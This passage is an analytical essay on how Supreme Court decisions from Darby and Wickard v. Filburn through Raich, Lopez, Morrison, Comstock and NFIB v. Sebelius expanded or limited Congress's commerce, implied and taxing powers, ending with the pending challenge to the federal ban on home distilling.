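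The line between manufacturing and commerce was hard to keep partly because the Court had already crossed it. In antitrust cases, it had applied federal law to workers who stopped production in order to stop interstate sales. If the government could punish a strike at a mine or a plant because of its effect on commerce, it was difficult to explain why the government could not also try to prevent one. Politics may also have influenced the result, though historians disagree about how much. President Franklin Roosevelt had just won reelection by a landslide and had proposed adding justices to the Court.

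Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, objected to the number of steps between a firing and its effect on interstate commerce. An employer fires a few men, the others grow discontented and may strike, the strike may reduce output, and lower output may mean fewer shipments. Madison had attacked this kind of chain in 1791. Hughes agreed that the power had to stop somewhere and warned against extending it to effects so remote that doing so would erase the distinction between national and local affairs. But on the same day the Court applied the act to a clothing maker in Richmond, Virginia, whose closing would hardly have disturbed the national economy, so the power was evidently not limited to companies the size of Jones & Laughlin.

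*United States v. Darby* (1941) erased what remained of the line. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage and maximum hours. It barred employers who broke these rules from shipping their goods across state lines, and it separately made it a crime to employ anyone on worse terms in producing goods for interstate trade. Fred Darby, who made lumber in Georgia, challenged both provisions. The Court overruled *Hammer* and upheld the shipping ban, holding that Congress may decide what crosses state lines and that courts do not review its motive. It then upheld direct control of wages as a way to enforce the shipping ban. It called the Tenth Amendment a "truism", which was close to Story's reading.

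The act also required employers to keep records of wages and hours, even for work on goods that stayed in Georgia. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), noted that the Supreme Court had an alternative ground for upholding the wage rule, which was that low wages had a large effect on interstate trade. The Court upheld the records rule only as an appropriate means to a legitimate end.

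In *Darby* the Court reasoned from the power over interstate trade to a ban on trade, then to rules on wages, and then to rules on records. It judged the wage and record rules by whether they served the ban, which Congress itself had created, and so treated a means as a new end. Marshall had defended the same move with the example of punishing mail robbery. But that is a modest addition to running a post office, while the wage rule governed most of the country's factories. Schwartz identifies *Darby* as the first case in which a majority applied *McCulloch*'s principle of implied powers to commerce.

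### Filburn's wheat

Darby made lumber to sell, but the next year the Court considered goods that might never leave the farm. Roscoe Filburn raised dairy cattle, poultry and some winter wheat on a small farm in Montgomery County, Ohio. He usually sold part of the wheat, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for his household and kept the rest for seed.

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 aimed to support the price of wheat by limiting supply. Each year the secretary of agriculture announced a national acreage, which officials divided among states, counties and farms. If the total supply exceeded a normal year's domestic use and exports by more than 35 percent, compulsory marketing quotas took effect unless more than a third of the farmers voting opposed them. In 1941, 81 percent voted in favor.

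Filburn's allotment was 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23. The extra 11.9 acres yielded 239 bushels, and the penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in all. He could avoid the penalty by storing the excess wheat or handing it over to the government, but not by using it at home. Congress had defined marketing to include feeding wheat to animals if the farmer sold the animals or their products, and it treated all threshed wheat above the quota as available for market.

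The Supreme Court acknowledged that it had never upheld federal control of production where the producer intended none of the product for interstate trade. Jackson's opinion for a unanimous Court upheld such control. Earlier decisions had established that regulating commerce includes regulating its prices, which Congress can raise by limiting supply or increasing demand. Home-grown wheat works against both methods, because rising prices may tempt the farmer to sell it, which adds to supply, and if he uses it himself he buys less wheat, which reduces demand. "Home-grown wheat in this sense competes with wheat in commerce", Jackson wrote. The quantity was also large. Wheat used on the farms that grew it varied by more than 20 percent of average production, which made it the least predictable part of demand.

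One farmer's 239 bushels could not move a national price, a problem Jackson answered with the aggregation rule. Congress may regulate a local activity, even one that is not commerce, if it has "a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce". A court measures that effect by taking the person's own contribution "together with that of many others similarly situated". If the total is substantial, Congress can regulate the person even though his own share is trivial. Sutherland had ruled out adding up contributions this way six years earlier.

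Adding up the effects makes practical sense, because if each farmer could escape regulation by showing that his own crop made no difference, every farmer could, and the price program would fail. But the rule cannot exclude any activity for being too small. Suppose each of *n* people has an effect *e* on the market. The court asks whether *n* times *e* is substantial, and for any *e* above zero, a large enough *n* will make it so. The result therefore depends on whom the court counts as "similarly situated".

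Filburn belonged to the farmers who had exceeded their allotments, the farmers who fed wheat to their own animals, and the larger group of everyone who consumed wheat they had grown. Jackson used the largest group. The act exempted any farm with fifteen acres of wheat or less, so the total consumption he relied on seems to have included much wheat that Congress had chosen not to regulate.

Jackson also refused to judge whether it was fair to force some farmers to buy what they could grow, and left such conflicts to Congress. Filburn probably got little sympathy on this point because the parties agreed that the program let him sell his wheat far above the world price. Farmers in the program received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents.

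### Who draws the class

In 1964 the Court extended this reasoning from farm prices to racial discrimination. It had held in 1883 that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains state governments and not private businesses, so Congress relied mainly on the commerce power when it banned discrimination by hotels and restaurants in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Heart of Atlanta Motel had 216 rooms and drew about three-quarters of its guests from outside Georgia. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, the Court found ample evidence that discrimination by such businesses made it hard for Black Americans to travel between states. It held that Congress could use the commerce power to remove that obstacle even though Congress was also addressing a moral wrong.

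Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, was a harder case because no one claimed that it served travelers from other states. It refused to seat Black customers but sold them takeout. In the year before the act passed, it had bought about $70,000 of meat from a local supplier, who got it from outside Alabama. In *Katzenbach v. McClung*, the Court cited Filburn's case and considered the restaurant's effect on commerce together with that of all others like it. Congress had heard that discrimination discouraged travel and new business, and that it reduced spending in restaurants and therefore the amount of food that moved between states. The Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for concluding that such discrimination affected interstate commerce.

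In *Perez v. United States*, a 1971 case about loan sharks, the Court held that once a class of activities falls within federal power, judges may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" of it, according to Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich*. Congress defines the class when it writes the statute, so it largely decides which activities a court will add together.

*Raich* was the hardest test of this power. California voters had legalized medical marijuana in 1996, but the federal Controlled Substances Act of 1970 banned it except for approved research. Diane Monson grew six plants for her own use on her doctor's recommendation. In August 2002, county officers concluded that she was obeying state law, but federal agents seized and destroyed the plants after a three-hour standoff. Angel Raich, whose doctor believed that going without marijuana might kill her, received hers free from two caregivers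 who grew it in California. Both women sued, arguing that Congress could not apply the act to people like them, though they did not dispute that it was valid in general.

Whether they were right depended largely on how one described people like them.

| The class | Who used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who grow or receive marijuana within one state, on a doctor's advice and under state law | The appeals court and the dissenters | No demonstrated effect on the national market, so outside federal power |
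| Everyone who grows marijuana for personal use | The majority | Likely to affect national supply and demand, so within it |
| Everyone who makes, distributes or possesses a controlled drug | Congress, in the act | A large interstate market, so plainly within it |

The Court voted six to three to uphold the act as applied to both women. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, found the case strikingly similar to Filburn's. He reasoned that drugs grown at home could leak into the illegal market and that officers could not easily tell them from the drugs already sold there. He noted that Raich used 2.5 ounces a week but that Oakland's rules let her keep three pounds, nearly twenty times as much. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, he called the regulated activities economic because a dictionary defined economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities".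 He wrote that the narrower class of patients might justify an exemption on policy grounds, but that the choice belonged to Congress.

Scalia agreed with the result but for a different reason. An activity that affects interstate commerce is not itself interstate commerce, he wrote, so the power to regulate it must come from the Necessary and Proper Clause. On this view, Congress may regulate even a noneconomic local activity if failing to do so would undercut a larger regulation of an interstate market. He thought the clause still limited Congress, because a measure must be reasonably adapted to a legitimate regulation and must respect state sovereignty. He also denied that his reasoning made *Lopez* (1995) and *Morrison* (2000) meaningless. In those cases, the Court had rejected laws whose link to commerce was too remote. A critic writing for the Cato Institute complained in *Gonzales v.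 Raich: Wickard v. Filburn Displaced* that Scalia, a leading advocate of original understanding, had not relied on it here.

Scalia was clearer than the majority about where the power comes from. Schwartz seems to overstate the change when he thinks that the Court abandoned *McCulloch*'s approach in Filburn's case by making the test of effects part of the definition of commerce. Jackson said that Filburn's activity might not be commerce, and he quoted the phrase "appropriate means to the attainment of a legitimate end" from a decision earlier in 1942, which is close to Marshall's language. But later courts tended to cite the Commerce Clause alone, which made an implied power look like an enumerated one.

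Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), accepted that a court has to look beyond the individual litigant, because otherwise anyone could escape regulation. But she argued that if courts always accept the class of activity Congress chose to regulate, a broad statute is more likely to survive than a narrow one, which gives Congress "a perverse incentive to legislate broadly". She proposed that judges look for objective markers of a narrower class, such as the distinction that state and federal law already drew between medical and recreational drug use. Her proposal would restore some control to the courts, but she admitted that the analysis might change from case to case, which would give Congress little guidance in drafting statutes.

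O'Connor also read Filburn's case more narrowly than Stevens did, because Congress had exempted small farms from the wheat quotas. She said the limit was six acres, though the Court's 1942 opinion put it at fifteen. Filburn's 23 acres exceeded both figures, so the Court had never approved federal control of a household garden. Stevens acknowledged the exemption but thought it showed only what Congress had chosen to do.

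### The case for the expansion and the case against it

The best defense of this growth is that states cannot solve some problems on their own. A state that banned child labor in 1918 raised its own manufacturers' costs, and it could not keep out cheaper goods from states that allowed child labor, because the Constitution forbids states to shut out each other's trade. If Congress couldn't act either, no government in the country could deal with the problem effectively. Similarly, sixteen states grew more wheat than they used and supplied the other thirty-two, so a state that limited its farmers' planting would mostly have helped farmers elsewhere. Schwartz argues that under *McCulloch*, having a national government that can meet national problems without relying on the states takes priority over limits drawn from the Constitution's list of powers. He faults the Court for departing from this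 in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), when it refused to let Congress use the commerce power to regulate people for doing nothing.

A related argument is that federal power should not depend on what the states do. The dissenters in *Raich* would have exempted patients because California's controls kept medical marijuana out of the wider market. The majority replied, quoting Marshall, that Congress need not rely on means "which another government may furnish or withhold". Hamilton made the same objection to Jefferson's test in 1791.

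These arguments justify less federal power than the Court has allowed. A court applying the aggregation rule asks whether an activity affects interstate commerce, not whether the states could handle the problem themselves. Many local activities have large combined effects on trade without creating any difficulty between states. The argument that states acting separately cannot solve some problems explains *Darby* very well and the wheat program fairly well. Whether it explains the medical marijuana decision depends on how much marijuana leaked from California into other states, and the Court did not require the government to prove that any did.

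The case against the expansion starts with the meaning of "commerce". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), argued that at the founding the word meant buying, selling, bartering and the related transport, not farming or manufacturing. In an earlier solo opinion, he had pointed out that the clause makes no sense with "manufacturing" in place of "commerce", because a company may import parts but cannot assemble a car "with" a foreign nation or an Indian tribe. Marshall's definition, "intercourse", is broader than Thomas's, but it doesn't obviously include growing wheat.

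This evidence can't settle the matter alone, since Scalia accepted that home-grown marijuana is not interstate commerce and still voted to uphold the law. Thomas called the question under the Necessary and Proper Clause "more difficult", and granted that a ban on all local growing might be plainly adapted to stopping the interstate trade. But he required an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between that trade and the ban as applied to these patients, and found none. Few Californians had registered to use medical marijuana, and any they diverted would be negligible in a market worth billions of dollars. Congress had declared the ban essential, but Thomas answered that Congress cannot set the scope of its own power by declaring its laws necessary.

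O'Connor objected that the Court's reasoning had no stopping point. She wrote that almost everything people buy has a homemade substitute. Care at home replaces daycare, charades replace a movie ticket, and a windowsill garden replaces a trip to the store. If an effect on demand is enough, Congress can regulate all of these. The Court's definition of economic activity barely limits this power, because they all involve producing or consuming something. Defenders can reply that Congress has never tried to regulate charades and that voters would punish it if it did, but that limit depends on elections and would be the same if the Constitution contained no list of powers.

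The history of prohibition strengthens the objection. In 1919 the country amended the Constitution to ban alcohol nationally. Before 1970, most federal drug laws were taxes, including the laws on opiates and cocaine in 1914 and on marijuana in 1937. In 1970 Congress banned marijuana outright with an ordinary statute. No one had amended the commerce power since 1919, although the Court had read it very differently since 1937. A defender of the expansion has to say either that earlier generations misunderstood their powers or that the same words came to cover more as the economy changed. The second answer is probably better for wheat and steel, but it is weaker for six marijuana plants in a private home.

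The justices may soon return to the question, since they agreed on October 19 to review the federal ban on distilling liquor at home (CBS News, *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor*, 2026). Dorf on Law's *Growing Wheat or Weed is Economic Activity, and so is Making Booze* (2026) argues that the aggregation rule easily supports the ban, because making liquor is economic activity whether or not the maker sells it. In August, Randy Barnett (2026), the law professor who represented Raich and Monson, urged the Court to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that distilling for one's own use is local and noneconomic.

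## How remote an implied power may be

The aggregation rule covers how small one person's effect on commerce may be, but not how many steps may separate a regulated act from interstate trade. In a connected economy, almost any act affects trade if one follows its consequences far enough. From 1937 until 1995, the Supreme Court struck down no federal law regulating private conduct as too remote from commerce.

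### From a school gun to the national economy

On March 10, 1992, a twelfth-grader, Alfonso Lopez, carried a concealed handgun and five bullets into his high school in San Antonio. Texas charged him, but the state case ended the next day, after federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. The act made it a federal crime to possess a gun at a school or within 1,000 feet of one. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

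The government tried to connect the gun to interstate commerce by three routes, which the Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) sets out:

- gun near a school → violent crime → financial losses → insurance costs spread across the country
- gun near a school → violent crime → fear of traveling to unsafe areas → less trade between states
- gun near a school → disrupted learning → worse education → less productive citizens → a weaker national economy

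The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, did not call any of these links false. He objected to the first item in each chain because having a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and he would not add up the effects of everyone who does it. He also objected to the later links because they would support federal control of much more than guns. The government admitted that its argument about the costs of crime would let Congress regulate all violent crime and anything that might lead to it. Rehnquist added that if Congress could regulate whatever affects people's productivity, it could regulate marriage, divorce and child custody.

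Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, offered a shorter chain: gun violence is a serious problem, it harms learning, and poor learning threatens trade. Rehnquist answered that a school's curriculum also affects learning, so by this reasoning Congress could write one for every school in the country. Shortening the chain did not meet his objection that many other activities could enter it partway along. The steel company's chain in 1937 was about as long as Breyer's, running from firing union members to a strike to lost shipments. But it ended with particular goods that would not cross a state line, and far fewer activities could enter it.

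The gun law had other weaknesses. It did not require prosecutors to prove a connection to commerce in each case, a requirement Congress added when it re-enacted the law. It was also not part of a larger regulation of a market. Congress had made no findings about how guns in schools affect trade, and Rehnquist wrote that findings might have helped where the effect was not "visible to the naked eye". He did not say whether fixing any one of these defects would have made the law constitutional. He admitted that earlier decisions had taken "long steps" toward giving Congress a general police power, and said the Court would go no further. This explains why he wanted a limit, but not why he drew it at this law.

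### A chain supported by evidence

The next major case tested whether findings would change the outcome. In the fall of 1994, two football players allegedly raped Christy Brzonkala, a first-year student at Virginia Tech. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *United States v. Morrison*, a university committee found too little evidence against one of them and suspended the other, Antonio Morrison, for two semesters. Dissatisfied with the university's response, Brzonkala sued both men under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court.

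Congress had held hearings for four years before passing the act. It found that such violence discourages women from traveling, from working for interstate businesses and from buying from them. It also found that the violence raises medical costs and lowers productivity, which reduces the supply of goods and the demand for them. The government therefore had the evidence it had lacked in *Lopez*.

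The government lost again, five votes to four, in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Rehnquist held that courts, not Congress, have the final say on whether an activity affects commerce enough to fall within federal power. He thought Congress's findings relied on the reasoning the Court had rejected in *Lopez*, since they traced violent crime through each of its consequences to some distant effect on trade. If the total economic effect of gender-motivated violence were enough, the effect of all violent crime, which includes it, would be too, and Congress could punish any murder. The Court concluded that Congress may not regulate noneconomic violent crime solely because of its combined effect on commerce. It also rejected the government's other defense, under the Fourteenth Amendment, because the law was directed at private individuals, not states.

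Justice David Souter, writing for the dissenters, replied that weighing evidence is Congress's job, and that Congress had gathered much more of it here than for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Court had upheld. Souter was right about the record. If the only question were whether each link holds in fact, this law should have been easier to defend than the 1964 Act as applied to Ollie's Barbecue. But under the majority's rule, more evidence of the same kind could not have made the law constitutional, because the conduct it covered was noneconomic.

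### What counts as economic

Much therefore depends on how courts classify an activity. Loan sharking, coal mining and running a hotel are easy to classify as economic, and assault as noneconomic, but home production is harder. Rehnquist treated Filburn's wheat growing as economic, which makes sense because Filburn was a commercial farmer. Under the *Raich* majority's dictionary definition, a patient who grows marijuana for her own use also engages in economic activity. Carrying a purchased gun past a school is not economic activity under that definition, even though the gun's buyer has had more contact with a market than the patient has.

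Lopez's conduct was more commercial than the Supreme Court's opinion suggests. According to the appeals court, he said he was to receive $40 for delivering the gun to another student. But the Court based its classification on the words of the statute, which did not require a sale or a payment, so it judged possession in general rather than what Lopez was doing.

Even then, a court has to choose how to describe the activity. In 2003 a federal appeals court heard a challenge from a California housing developer whose project threatened a rare toad protected by the Endangered Species Act. The court decided that the government was regulating the construction of houses for sale, and upheld the restriction. If the court had described the activity as harming toads, it would hardly have been economic. A hiker who trampled one of the toads would be harder to describe in commercial terms. Rehnquist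 had criticized Breyer for treating schools as commercial, arguing that any activity looks commercial at some level of generality, but his own test has the same difficulty.

Congress could also get around the classification. *Lopez* left room for the argument Scalia later made in *Raich*, that a larger regulation of a market may reach noneconomic activity. Congress could therefore argue for a ban on guns near schools as part of a comprehensive law on the gun market, even though the gun Lopez carried would have had the same effect on trade under that law as under the law the Court struck down.

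The distinction does not measure how remote an activity is from commerce. Violent crime surely costs the national economy more than six marijuana plants do. Its best defense is practical. It leaves most crime and family life to the states without requiring judges to estimate economic effects they have no good way to measure. It works fairly well for ordinary crimes but gives little guidance when a court could reasonably describe the same conduct in two ways.

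*Raich* also made it uncertain how firm the distinction was. In 2009 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let the government detain sexually dangerous prisoners after their sentences ended. The law professor Ilya Somin, in *The Comstock Case, Gonzales v. Raich, and the Limits of Federal Power*, agreed with the result but thought it probably conflicted with *Raich*. At the Supreme Court, the government relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause and its power over its own prisoners, not on the commerce power. This surprised Somin (2009), who was then drafting a brief against the law, and in *Why Didn’t the Federal Government Even Try to Argue the Commerce Clause* he asked why the government had given up the commerce argument.

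### From post offices to civil commitment

Congress passed the detention law in 2006. It applies to people in federal custody who have committed or attempted sexual violence or child molestation, and who would have serious difficulty refraining from it because of a mental illness. If the government proves this by "clear and convincing evidence", a judge can order the person held for treatment until he is no longer dangerous or a state takes charge of him. Lawyers call this civil commitment because its stated purpose is not punishment. Late that year, the government began proceedings against five men in North Carolina, including Graydon Comstock. Three had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography and one to sexually abusing a minor. The fifth was charged with aggravated sexual abuse of a minor, but a court had found him mentally unfit for trial.

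The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It considered only whether Congress had the power to pass it and left aside whether it violated the prisoners' rights. The chains in *Lopez* and *Morrison* consisted mostly of causes and effects. The chain in this case consisted of powers, each inferred as a means of carrying out the one before it. With Marshall's example of the mail as the starting point, it runs as follows:

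1. The Constitution lists a power to establish post offices.
2. To protect the mail, Congress may punish people who rob it.
3. To punish them, it may build prisons and hold them there.
4. As their custodian, it may run the prisons safely and protect the public from the people it holds.
5. To protect the public, it may keep a dangerous, mentally ill prisoner after his sentence ends.

The prisoners' lawyers argued that Congress may go only one step beyond a listed power. In *United States v. Comstock*, Breyer (2010) wrote for five justices that this rule conflicted with earlier decisions. Marshall's mail example already involved two steps. In 1879 the Court had inferred that the war powers let Congress grant military pensions, and that the power to grant pensions let it punish people who stole them.

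Breyer based the decision on five considerations, which he took together:

- The Necessary and Proper Clause is broad, and a law need only be a rational means of carrying out a listed power.
- Congress had provided for the commitment of mentally ill federal prisoners since the 1850s, and since 1949 had allowed it to continue after a sentence. The 2006 law was a modest addition.
- The government had sound reasons to act as custodian. It could surely refuse to release a prisoner with a dangerous contagious disease, and Breyer saw no reason to treat a dangerous mental illness differently. Years in a distant federal prison could also leave a man with no state willing to take responsibility for him.
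- The law respected the states, since the attorney general had to ask them to take custody and hand the prisoner over to one that agreed.
- The links to a listed power were not too weak and the law was narrow. The government had used it against 105 people, out of more than 188,000 federal prisoners.

These considerations do not form much of a test. The breadth of the clause is the same in every case, so it cannot help separate valid laws from invalid ones. Breyer did not say how much weight the others carry. Justice Thomas (2010), dissenting in *United States v. Comstock*, asked what would happen to a law that satisfied only three or four of the considerations.

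Two justices agreed with the result but wanted a stricter standard. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts should look at the strength of the chain, not the number of its links. He thought that describing a law as one more step in a chain only began the inquiry. He quoted a letter of 1800 in which Jefferson compared linking powers this way to the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built", where each verse adds a line to the last. For laws based on commerce, Kennedy said, the Court had required "a demonstrated link in fact, based on empirical demonstration", and the Necessary and Proper Clause should require at least as much. He said courts should also ask whether a law damages essential features of state sovereignty. He thought this law passed, because it covered few people and long imprisonment often left them without a home state.

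Justice Samuel Alito also denied that it was enough for a judge to imagine some rational connection, but he found a "substantial link" here. Congress may recapture escaped prisoners, and he saw commitment as similar, since federal imprisonment would otherwise keep these prisoners from being committed by a state.

Thomas accepted much of the chain, including federal crimes, prisons and the care of prisoners. But he tested each law against the listed power at the start of the chain, not the implied power just before it. Punishing mail robbery protects the mail, and so does a prison that holds mail robbers. He gave three reasons why the 2006 law fails this test. The law does not require any connection between the prisoner's federal crime and his sexual dangerousness, and the government conceded that nearly 20 percent of the people it had tried to detain under the law had never faced a federal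 charge involving sexual violence. The law also allows detention after the power to punish has run out. Finally, the government does not have to show that the person is likely to break a federal law in the future, rather than a state law.

Scalia joined Thomas's dissent except the part in which Thomas objected to justifying a law by its relation to other implied powers, so only Thomas fully endorsed the narrowest view of how implied powers can be chained together.

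The disagreement over facts was closer. The main evidence that states would refuse these prisoners was a 1945 study by a committee of judges. Thomas noted that by 2010, 22 states had similar commitment laws. Yet the government's lawyer told the Court that states did not usually take responsibility when asked. Thomas cited this to show that the offer to the states meant little, but it also supports the claim that federal prisoners would go free. Twenty-nine states supported the federal law, partly because committing one person cost about $64,000 a year. Thomas replied that Congress does not gain a power because states would rather not pay.

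Thomas seems to have the better argument about the last link. Breyer said that the listed power that supports a prisoner's conviction also justifies committing him. But keeping a mail robber in custody because he may commit a sexual assault does little for the post office. The law is easier to defend on Alito's ground, that the government should deal with a danger its own prisons have made harder for states to manage. Somin called the decision a step toward treating the clause as "a virtual blank check".

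One of the limits Breyer relied on soon became less secure. In 2010 the government had told the Court that its power to commit someone depended on federal custody, and did not extend to anyone who had left prison and completed supervised release. Three years later, as SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Kebodeaux* records, the Court held by seven votes to two that Congress could require Anthony Kebodeaux to register as a sex offender, even though he had finished his federal sentence and was no longer in custody. Registration was a much lighter burden than detention, and the majority relied on an earlier federal registration duty that already applied when he was released.

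### Counting links or measuring the chain

These cases suggest three rules for limiting a chain. A court could cap the number of links, require each link to be strong, or require a strong connection between the law and the listed power where the chain begins. The table applies each rule to five measures. The entries are estimates except in the last column, which gives the Court's decisions.

| Measure | At most one inferred power | Every link strong | Strong connection to the listed power | Court's decision |
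|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing mail robbers | Fails, as Marshall described it | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| Protecting union members at a steel company | Passes | Passes | Passes | Upheld |
| Banning guns near schools | Passes | Doubtful | Fails | Struck down |
| Suits over gender-motivated violence | Passes | Passes, on Congress's evidence | Disputed | Struck down |
| Holding dangerous prisoners after their sentences | Fails | Last link disputed | Disputed | Upheld |

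A cap on the number of powers inferred in a chain works badly. It would forbid Congress to punish mail robbers but permit the gun ban, which takes only one inference from the commerce power. A cap on the number of causes and effects would be no better, because it would threaten the steel decision. Lawyers can also change the count by describing the steps differently. Marshall inferred the power to carry mail from the power to establish post offices, and then inferred the power to punish robbers from the power to carry mail, while Thomas linked the punishment directly to post offices.

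A test that requires each link to be strong can still allow a weak chain, because doubt accumulates with each link. Suppose that five links are each 90 percent likely to hold and are independent of one another. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With seven such links, it falls below half. For a chain of five to be 90 percent likely to hold, each link would need to be about 98 percent likely. This is only an illustration, since courts do not multiply probabilities this way and real links are seldom independent. If all five tended to hold or fail together, the whole chain could be as reliable as a single link. Still, the arithmetic fits Madison's complaint in 1791 that a series of reasonable steps could end almost anywhere.

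A link can also be certain to hold but pass on little of the effect. If each of five steps passes on half the effect of the one before, only about 3 percent remains at the end. Aggregation can make up for this loss, which may explain why Rehnquist refused to aggregate noneconomic crime. But it cannot make a doubtful link more likely to hold.

The best of these rules is to judge the connection as a whole, because comparing the final measure with the listed power reveals weakness that builds up gradually. But judges still have to decide how strong the connection must be and which purpose the law actually serves. In *Comstock*, Kennedy and Thomas both looked beyond the number of links but disagreed about the result. The rule also doesn't fully explain *Morrison*, where the majority's main concern was how much else the same reasoning would allow.

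All three rules also omit Madison's other objection to the bank, that some powers are too important to infer even when they are only one step removed from a listed power.

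## What "proper" adds: independent powers, pretext and the home-distilling case

In *McCulloch*, Marshall agreed with Madison that some powers are too important to infer, but he denied that the power to charter a bank was one of them. He gave making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce as examples of "a great substantive and independent power", which Congress could hold only if the Constitution named it. Creating a corporation was different, because nobody creates one for its own sake. People incorporate a college so that it can teach and a city so that it can govern itself, and Congress had incorporated the bank to help manage the country's money.

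Marshall's other limit barred Congress from using a listed power as a pretext for pursuing an end that the Constitution had not entrusted to it. Under these two limits, a law that is very useful for carrying out a listed power can still fail, either because it exercises too large a power or because its stated purpose is not its real one.

Lawyers now usually attach both limits to the word "proper", which gives little guidance by itself. In *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, Judge Edith Jones (2026) consulted early dictionaries and found meanings such as "fit", "suitable" and "correct". She found Hamilton more helpful, because he wrote in *Federalist*, no. 33, that the propriety of a law depends on the nature of the powers behind it. She also cited a 2003 article by Randy Barnett, who argued that judges can test whether a law is proper by checking it against the separation of powers, federalism,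 and the rights the people kept for themselves.

### Telling an independent power from an incidental one

Marshall's three examples of independent powers are all on the Constitution's list, so they do not show how to recognize one that is missing from it. He excluded corporations because they are only ever a means, but that does not work well as a general test either. Armies are also usually a means, yet the drafters listed the power to raise them separately. Conversely, no clause expressly gives Congress the power to take private land for public use, and taking a family's farm seems more drastic than chartering a bank. The Court nevertheless let the federal government take land in Cincinnati for a post office in the 1870s.

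The Court made little use of Marshall's distinction until *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbade health insurers to reject sick customers or charge them more. Healthy people could then save money by waiting until they fell ill to buy insurance, which would leave insurers with mostly sick customers and drive up prices. Congress therefore required most people to carry insurance or make a payment to the government. The government defended this mandate partly as a way to make the insurer rules work, and those rules plainly regulated commerce.

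Chief Justice John Roberts answered that even if the mandate was necessary to those rules, it was not a proper means. In earlier cases, he wrote, Congress had used powers "derivative of, and in service to, a granted power". The prisoners in *Comstock*, for example, were already in federal custody when the government sought to keep them. The mandate applied to people who had stayed out of the insurance market, and Roberts thought it would let Congress extend its power to people otherwise beyond it.

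Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, replied that the Court had already recognized implied powers to imprison people, to hold them after their sentences ended and to create a national bank. She asked how a judge should tell an independent power from a derivative one, and complained that Roberts had in effect told lower courts, "You will know it when you see it."

Roberts's opinion does offer a usable test, which is whether the people a law controls have already entered a field that Congress governs. But the test does not measure how great a power is. A prisoner held under the law in *Comstock* could lose his freedom for life, while someone who ignored the mandate owed a limited payment. The opinion's authority is also uncertain because no single opinion on the point had a majority. Four dissenters agreed with Roberts that the Necessary and Proper Clause could not support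 the mandate, but they wrote separately.

### Taxes that work like punishments

The pretext limit has mattered most for taxes, because a high enough tax can stop an activity as effectively as a ban. After the Court struck down the first federal child labor law in 1918, Congress tried again with a tax of a tenth of a year's net profits on any factory that knowingly employed a child under fourteen, with similar rules for mines and for the working hours of older children. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina paid more than $6,000 for employing a boy under fourteen, then sued to recover the money.

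In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. Chief Justice William Howard Taft pointed to several features that an ordinary tax would not have. An employer owed the same share of its profits whether it had hired one child or five hundred. An employer who did not know a child's age owed nothing, though people normally owe taxes regardless of what they know. Labor Department inspectors, as well as those from the Treasury, could enter the factories. Taft wrote that "a court must be blind not to see" that Congress meant to stop child labor. He feared that if the Court upheld the tax, Congress could take over any subject left to the states by writing detailed rules and taxing everyone who broke them.

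Other decisions are hard to reconcile with this one.

| What Congress taxed | The charge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Margarine colored to look like butter | 10 cents a pound, against a quarter of a cent if uncolored | Upheld, 1904 |
| Employing young children | A tenth of the year's net profits | Struck down, 1922 |
| Selling liquor in violation of state law | $1,000 a year, on top of an ordinary tax of $25 | Struck down, 1935 |
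| Dealing in firearms | $200 a year | Upheld, 1937 |
| Transferring marijuana to an unregistered buyer | $100 an ounce | Upheld, 1950 |

The margarine tax protected butter makers, and few people can have thought its main purpose was revenue. The two taxes that failed differed from the others because they fell on people for breaking a rule, rather than on a product or a business. In the firearms case the Court said that a tax is no less a tax "because it has a regulatory effect", and it declined to search for hidden motives. The issue became less pressing after *Darby*, because Congress could then forbid child labor directly under the commerce power and had no need to disguise the rule as a tax. Still, the practice continues. The National Taxpayers Union (2026) told the Supreme Court that in many areas Congress has used the taxing power for far more than raising revenue.

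Roberts returned to Taft's list in 2012. After rejecting the insurance mandate as a regulation of commerce, he upheld the payment for going uninsured as a tax, this time with a majority. For most people the payment would be much less than the price of insurance. It did not depend on what a person knew, and the IRS collected it without the threat of prosecution. Congress had called the payment a penalty, but Roberts judged it by how it worked, as Taft had when he found that the child labor tax was really a penalty.

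Because the payment was a tax, people could lawfully go without insurance as long as they paid. Roberts wrote that the taxing power lets Congress require someone to pay money into the Treasury, "no more". That limit became central to the dispute over home distilling, where the law offers no option to pay.

### The ban on stills at home

Congress first taxed spirits in 1791, at Hamilton's urging. Americans evaded the tax from the start, and in western Pennsylvania they took up arms against it. After the Civil War, the government tried to make the tax collectable. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* quotes an 1866 report in which a revenue commission warned that "fraud will prevail" without constant inspection, and that inspection would be impossible if anyone could distill without restriction. That July, Congress prohibited stills in several places, including "any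 dwelling-house".

In 1867 a House committee that had heard more than a month of testimony estimated that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made "under the present law" had escaped the tax. Congress had already banned home stills by then, and in 1868 it passed a much longer law that kept the ban and added other restrictions. Both appeals courts date the ban to 1868, which makes it look like a response to the estimate. The estimate supports Congress's decision to keep the ban, but it also suggests that the ban had done little good in its first months.

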